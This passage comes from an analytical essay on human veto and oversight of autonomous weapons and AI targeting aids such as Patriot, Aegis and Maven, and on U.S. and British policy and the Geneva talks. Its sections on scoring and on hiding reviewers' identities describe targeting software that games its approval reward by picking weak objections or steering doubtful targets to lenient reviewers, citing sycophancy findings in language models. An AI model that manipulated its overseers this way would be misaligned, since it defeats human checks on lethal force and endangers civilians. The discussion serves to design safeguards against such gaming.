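| Protect people who refuse | None | 75 minutes to recheck 15 refusals |

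These delays are acceptable for a strike planned days ahead. A crew facing a missile can't spend 30 seconds on an objection, so the designers of its system would have to rely on the remedies that add no steps before the decision.

Reviewers can run out of judgement as well as time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that judgement is a finite resource that fatigue and overload deplete. Their argument is philosophical and they offer no measurements, but it is a good reason to propose fewer targets when each one needs more checking. Otherwise, reviewers may give the fiftieth objection no attention.

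### Scoring by what the targets were

If the aid earns one point for each right target that operators approve and loses 10 for each wrong one, the plain display scores 52 and the persuasive one 7. Like the penalty for hitting friendly forces, this scoring works only if investigators discover enough of the mistakes. If they discover fewer than one wrong strike in ten, the persuasive display still scores higher.

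If designers score all 100 proposals, including those that operators refused, both displays score minus 10 because the proposed targets are the same. The designers would therefore have to choose between the displays themselves, by testing operators with planted errors.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports rewarding the truth, but their questions had answers that someone could look up. Such answers are rarely available in war, and governments don't always look for them. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its programme for reducing civilian harm. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

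Larry Lewis, a former US adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk, whoever made the decision, is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Counting strikes or approved targets can't replace that check, because neither count measures harm to civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced that harm.

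### Showing the evidence against a target

Like the Patriot display suggested earlier, a targeting aid could show operators reasons for doubt by putting the strongest evidence against each target beside the evidence for it. Satellite images of the school at Minab showed brightly painted walls and sports facilities, which should have raised doubt that the building was military.

The learning software that selects evidence for firing shouldn't also select the evidence against it. If it earns points when operators approve a strike, it will learn to pick objections they can easily dismiss. A separate program or team should look for objections, and the system's designers should judge it by how many prove correct. They should also count false objections, because operators who see an objection on every target will soon stop reading them.

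Maven has already changed in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news report based partly on Bloomberg's, says that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, point out inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct outdated entries in the military's main databases. Staff who expected warnings before the Minab strike may rely on the new ones even more, so instead of an empty box, the display should show what the software checked and the date of each source, as in "No objection found in images from last week."

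### Hiding who approves what

If software can identify who will review a proposal, it can adapt to that person. Suppose one reviewer rejects 70 per cent of wrong targets and another only 20 per cent. If ten wrong targets are divided equally between them at random, they will reject 4.5 on average. If the software learns to send doubtful cases to the lenient reviewer, that reviewer may reject only two of the ten.

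There is some evidence of this kind of tailoring in language models. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with a different person raised it too, so removing names isn't enough. A reviewer's unit, working hours or speed of response could also identify them.

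The training data should leave out all details that identify reviewers, and a separate program should assign proposals to reviewers at random. Random assignment has almost no downside unless some targets need a specialist. Auditors must still be able to see who approved what, so those records must be kept where the learning software can't read them. Hiding identities won't prevent persuasion that works on everybody, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

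### When operators approve almost everything

A very high approval rate can mean excellent software or inattentive reviewers. If a share $w$ of the proposals is wrong and operators approve a share $a$, then the share of proposals that are both wrong and approved is at least

$$a-(1-w).$$

If 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers approve 95, at least five wrong targets get through, even if reviewers never reject a right one. If they approve 85, the formula no longer gives a minimum above zero, but in the example three wrong targets still get through.

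If approvals rise suddenly, somebody should find out whether the proposals have improved or the checking has got worse, even when nobody knows $w$, and preferably before the strikes take place. If operators normally approve 85 proposals in 100 and judge each one independently, chance alone would produce 95 or more approvals in fewer than two batches per thousand. If eight of 95 approvals are wrong, a random sample of 20 approvals has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight. The people rechecking the sample need the original intelligence, because the persuasive display could mislead them too.

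Commanders shouldn't demand a minimum number of refusals, because reviewers who had to reject one target in ten could meet the quota by rejecting valid ones.

### Protecting people who refuse

Reviewers may approve a doubtful target because refusing is worse for their careers. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides the software can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who accepts bad advice can blame the software. Suppose both mistakes bring the same blame when noticed, but superiors notice every wrongful refusal and only one wrong strike in ten. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would then refuse a target only when more than 91 per cent sure it was wrong.

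Superiors could begin by leaving the number of approved targets out of performance reviews and counting a refusal as completed work. Any requirement to explain a refusal should apply to approvals too. A second reviewer who rechecks refusals shouldn't answer to whoever needs the targets. In the example, rechecking all 15 refusals would take 75 minutes and might recover some of the eight right targets.

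Protecting reviewers from punishment for refusing may lead them to refuse more valid targets as well as more invalid ones, so auditors should check a sample of both approvals and refusals. Reviewers who refuse carelessly need more training, but those who had good reason to doubt a target should not be punished because it later proved valid.

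## Checking the arrangement against policy and law

An operator can refuse a shot only if the people who designed and approved the weapon provided a way to do so. The best-known rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

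A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so a weapon can comply with the directive even if nobody approves each shot or has time to veto it. The directive also doesn't ban any kind of weapon, as an article in Lawfare points out, but it does determine which ones need an extra review.

Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticizes the directive for never making clear what level of judgment is "appropriate". This is a problem for designers because one team could give operators 2 seconds to stop a shot, another could give them 40, and both could claim to comply. But the vagueness has a purpose, because a fixed number of seconds that suited a drone circling over a road could make a ship's missile defence useless.

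### How the directive treats consent and veto

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to consent mode. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Veto mode falls in the second class, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous under American policy.

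An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general type of target doesn't count as a group. On an Aegis ship, a doctrine statement covering anything that flies low and fast and doesn't send a friendly reply describes a type. A crew that sets this statement to Auto-Special has therefore not selected the aircraft that later match it, and the system is working as an autonomous weapon.

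Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive systems if an operator supervises them:

| Arrangement | Class under the directive | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets an operator has selected, and has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Defends a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
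| Loitering munition that picks its own targets to attack while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same munition with no link to an operator | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption covers local defence against attacks that are too urgent or too numerous for people to handle one by one, and the targets must be equipment, not people. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and displays. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification of these waivers.

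Exempting missile defence is reasonable because it is urgent, but Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while doing this kind of work. The exemption also applies only to "supervised" systems, which the directive defines as those whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier invented example, the upgraded system gave its operator less than 2 seconds to stop a shot at a fast object, which seems too short to meet that definition.

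Officials already have to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. They could include the measured veto window for each type of target and the share of planted errors that crews stopped in time. A reviewer could then see whether the crews were actually supervising the weapon.

### When the weapon can't do what its commander intended

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

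Suppose an operator approves a loitering munition's attack on a vehicle for ten minutes within one square kilometre, and jamming then cuts the link. The drone may still attack during those ten minutes if the vehicle has stayed inside that area. After that, it needs a new approval, which it cannot receive, so it must call off the attack. The rule therefore permits a drone to carry on with its last approved target, but only within limits that somebody set beforehand. If the commander's only limit was "today, in this province", the drone could comply and still hit a bus that had pulled up beside the vehicle hours after the operator last saw it.

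Several other requirements match remedies that the accidents suggested:

| The directive requires | What a designer could show |
|---|---|
| A display that makes clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | Crews correctly predict what will happen if they do nothing |
| Clear feedback on the system's status | The screen marks IFF as faulty within seconds of a failure |
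| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | A crew can stop one engagement without shutting down the whole defence |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Crews face planted errors while under jamming |
| New tests when software changes produce new operating states | Evaluators test each combination of engagement mode and launcher status |

The last row would have mattered for Patriot in 2003, because testing automatic mode with the launchers on standby might have exposed the danger before the F/A-18 accident.

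The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and it states that this doesn't mean never engaging. A system therefore can't meet the standard by vetoing every shot, and its designer has to count mistaken vetoes as well as unintended engagements.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to check a design against, but anyone relying on it should first look for a replacement.

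Even a new version of the directive may not last long. The directive dates from 2012 and had its first major revision in 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), but the memorandum now requires a review every year. A weapon can take a decade to develop, so its designers will do better to keep measured evidence about the veto than to base their justification on one year's wording.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports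 that guidance for setting up the new command came out exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto over each shot would satisfy that definition, but so would having a team switch the system off after noticing a pattern of wrong shots, which would be too late to save the first aircraft.

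People also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an autonomous weapon now includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers force. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) agrees that people use the term "autonomous weapons" inconsistently but favours a more modest update.

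The definition matters most for targeting aids such as Maven. The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons. Even in a weapon, software may find, rank and suggest targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator makes the final decision. A reviewer who approves a target every 20 seconds makes that decision only formally. The broader definition would bring this software under the directive's rules on displays and testing, which is a good reason to adopt some version of it. But if it covered every program that combines sensor data, the three senior officials would have far too much to review.

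A related dispute concerns who may restrict the software. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after it refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The government has good reasons not to let a supplier switch off a missile defence during a war, but the result is that any veto has to belong to the armed forces.

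### Britain and the Geneva talks

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", though Parliament's science office, POST, describes the policy as "meaningful human control". The ministry's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It accepts that people can provide this involvement by setting a system's operating limits in advance as well as by supervising it live. A British designer could therefore comply without giving anyone a veto over a particular shot.

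International law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons yet. In November 2026, states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva for their seventh review conference. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

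The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026), who criticises the outcome in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

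A binding rule from this process is unlikely before 2029, if one comes at all, but the existing laws of war still apply. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain but not the United States, requires those conducting an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. They can do this only while they can stop the weapon, so if a designer removes the veto early in an attack, they can no longer comply.

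### A legal minimum of five seconds

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has argued for the legal minimum mentioned earlier. It wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

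ARI cites research on how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, and that extra time beyond about seven seconds adds little. It presents five seconds as the lower end of what might work and accepts that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who want them to question the machine.

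Five seconds looks very short beside the earlier veto windows. These figures use the same invented operator, whose median response is 12 seconds:

| Situation | Veto window | Meets a five-second rule | Stops that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow object, one shot | 38 s | Yes | 99% |
| Loitering munition in its dive | 25 s | Yes | 93% |
| Slow object, with time left for a second shot | 23 s | Yes | 90% |
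| Exactly the legal minimum | 5 s | Yes | 4% |
| Fast object, after the upgrade | Under 2 s | No | Almost none |

At the legal minimum, an operator who correctly judged 70 per cent of wrong engagements would stop about 3 per cent of them. The median response would have to be about 2.2 seconds for 95 per cent of stops to arrive within five seconds. Drivers can press a button nearly that fast, but an operator must first work out whether a symbol on a screen is an airliner.

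ARI's own argument raises the same doubt. ARI states that an operator can't process and override the machine's recommendation in an engagement of ten seconds or less, so it makes no difference whether the system is in manual or automatic mode. If that is right, a five-second minimum could let a weapon's owners advertise a veto that is still useless.

The rule would not have stopped most of the mistaken shots described earlier. The captain of the Vincennes knew of a possible threat for about four minutes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute by the British account, though ARI uses an estimate of less than ten seconds. If the British account is right, people in both cases had far more time than the proposed minimum but lacked the right information.

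A countdown might have changed the outcome of the Patriot's F/A-18 accident. If Hawley's account is correct, the tactical director only wanted the launchers ready and did not expect a launch. Someone who sees an unexpected countdown right after giving an order has little to work out, and could plausibly shout "stop" within five seconds. But the crew thought they were defending against a ballistic missile, so the exemption for urgent defence would probably have applied.

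The exemption is necessary because the rule could do harm without it. In the example with the fast object, waiting five seconds would move the interception from 6 km away to 4.5 km, inside the minimum safe distance. But the exemption covers most of the weapons that armed forces are known to have used in veto mode.

The law would therefore mainly affect weapons used to attack, such as drones that choose their own targets. Many of them would comply easily while their link worked. A drone without a link could not comply, because it could not give anyone five seconds to decide. It would need a waiver, which a commander would have to justify to Congress. ARI lists this shift in the burden of proof as a second function of the rule, and it is a better argument for the proposal than the five seconds.

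Congress would also have to define how the five seconds are measured. In the invented example, the software takes two seconds to display a proposed engagement, and the launcher needs five uninterruptible seconds. If the law measured from classification to launch, the system could comply with a seven-second gap that left the operator no time to veto. The period should start when the alert appears and end at the last moment when a veto still works. The law also has to cover simultaneous proposals, since five of them in five seconds leave the operator one second for each.

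Finally, the law would have to settle whether an operator's silence counts as permission to fire. ARI describes its rule as making semi-autonomous operation the norm, but a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires is in veto mode, which the directive classes as autonomous. To be semi-autonomous, the weapon would have to hold fire until somebody approved the target.

A performance standard would be harder to satisfy with a pause too short to be useful. The law could require a window long enough for crews to complete 95 per cent of their stops in tests, which would be 27 seconds for the hypothetical operator. The armed forces would have to time their crews to set the window, and better displays would let them shorten it.

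### Control through design

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, thinks it is a mistake to look for control in the last seconds before a weapon fires. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must judge from its movements and surroundings whether it is dangerous. Santoro disputes the usual conclusion that only a human can make this judgement. He argues that if the clues are regular enough to guide a human, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a tired person under pressure to do better.

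He then argues that somebody has to choose between missing real threats and hitting innocent people, and should do so beforehand, in doctrine and design. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as engagements drifting from the expected pattern, and would step in then rather than second-guess single shots.

This is convincing when the operator has only the same information as the machine. The responsibility model described earlier leads to the same conclusion, since a person with no separate evidence has little to add to a more accurate machine. Santoro also rejects the last-second override only as the *primary* safeguard, and the 4 per cent figure in the table supports him.

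But operators often have information that the machine lacks. Commander Carlson recognised the Iranian airliner partly because it didn't react to his ship's radar, and a radio call warned the Gettysburg's group that the cruiser was firing on friendly jets. Engineers could in principle feed such clues into a model, but only if they think of them before the accident, whereas a person who hears the radio call can act on it immediately.

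Systemic faults also take longer to detect when a weapon seldom fires. If supervisors had needed two wrong engagements to conclude that Patriot had a systemic fault in 2003, they would have waited 11 days after it hit the Tornado, until it hit the F/A-18. They would do better to monitor the inputs to its decisions, for instance by counting missing IFF replies.

Moving human control into the design stage doesn't remove human error, as Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles showed. A late veto gives someone else a chance to catch such a mistake if they have separate evidence and enough time.

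ARI and Santoro agree on more than their proposals suggest. ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures and the situations where nobody should use it. A designer can provide this document and adopt Santoro's monitoring whether or not the law guarantees five seconds.

### Whether the operator's role is already empty

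Bode and Watts doubt that current practice is worth protecting. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), their study of air defence, they argue that decades of automation have made a smaller human role seem normal. According to ARI's summary of their findings, operators now tend to approve the machine's decisions. To decide for themselves, they would need to understand how the system works, know what is happening around them and be able to examine the system's output critically.

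The cases described earlier only partly support this. Patriot's crews tended to trust its labels, but the captain of the Vincennes held fire for a time despite his adviser's request. The warning is still useful to anyone interpreting a flexible policy. If "appropriate" human judgment comes to mean whatever existing systems provide, a designer could justify a weak veto by citing an older one that was just as weak.

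The Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the targets, area, duration and setting, and requiring effective supervision with a chance to intervene in time. JURIST reports that after the Geneva conference, the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

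A ban on targeting people has an advantage over a rule about how many seconds an operator gets, because it doesn't depend on the operator's speed or attention. It would still allow most missile defence, which targets objects. For the same reason, it would not have protected the crew of the Tornado that Patriot's software misclassified as a missile, so systems that target objects would still need a working veto.

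### Who answers for a veto that could not work

Suppose a system in veto mode destroys an airliner after giving its operator five seconds to press the stop button. An investigation could easily blame the operator for not pressing it in time. But if 96 in 100 trained operators would also have been too late, punishing this one would be unfair and would not prevent another such accident.

Santoro proposes extending a distinction that military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures would answer differently from one who ignored a known fault, and so would a procurement officer who skipped the checks. For an unusable veto, investigators could begin with the reason it failed:

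| Why the veto failed | Whose decisions to examine first |
|---|---|
| The window was too short for trained crews | Those who approved veto mode for that type of target |
| The evidence never reached the screen | The designers, and the officials who accepted the test results |
| The crew did not know about a fault | Those who knew and did not pass it on |
| The link was down | Those who chose what the weapon does without a link |
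| The operator had time, evidence and a working control | The operator |

The June memorandum holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for how they use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it places this accountability with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders can answer for the mode they chose, but they may not know that a contractor's update cut the veto window from 20 seconds to five. The chain of command may also be slow to examine itself in public, as it has been over the school strike in Minab.

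It would help to have a named official sign a record before the weapon enters service. For each type of target, the official would accept the measured veto window, the share of planted errors that crews stopped in time, and what the weapon does by default if the link fails. A commander who switched on veto mode would see the record and sign for the decision to use that mode in that airspace. If the record showed that crews stopped only 3 per cent of wrong shots, nobody could later present the operator as the main safeguard.

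The record would also protect people who made a reasonable choice that ended badly. A commander who turns on veto mode during a heavy missile attack may be right to do so even if the system then hits a friendly aircraft. Leaving it on for three weeks afterwards with no further attacks would be much harder to defend.

Sometimes a weapon will kill the wrong people even though everyone involved acted reasonably. Punishing an individual would then be wrong, but the state can still compensate the families and publish what happened. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.
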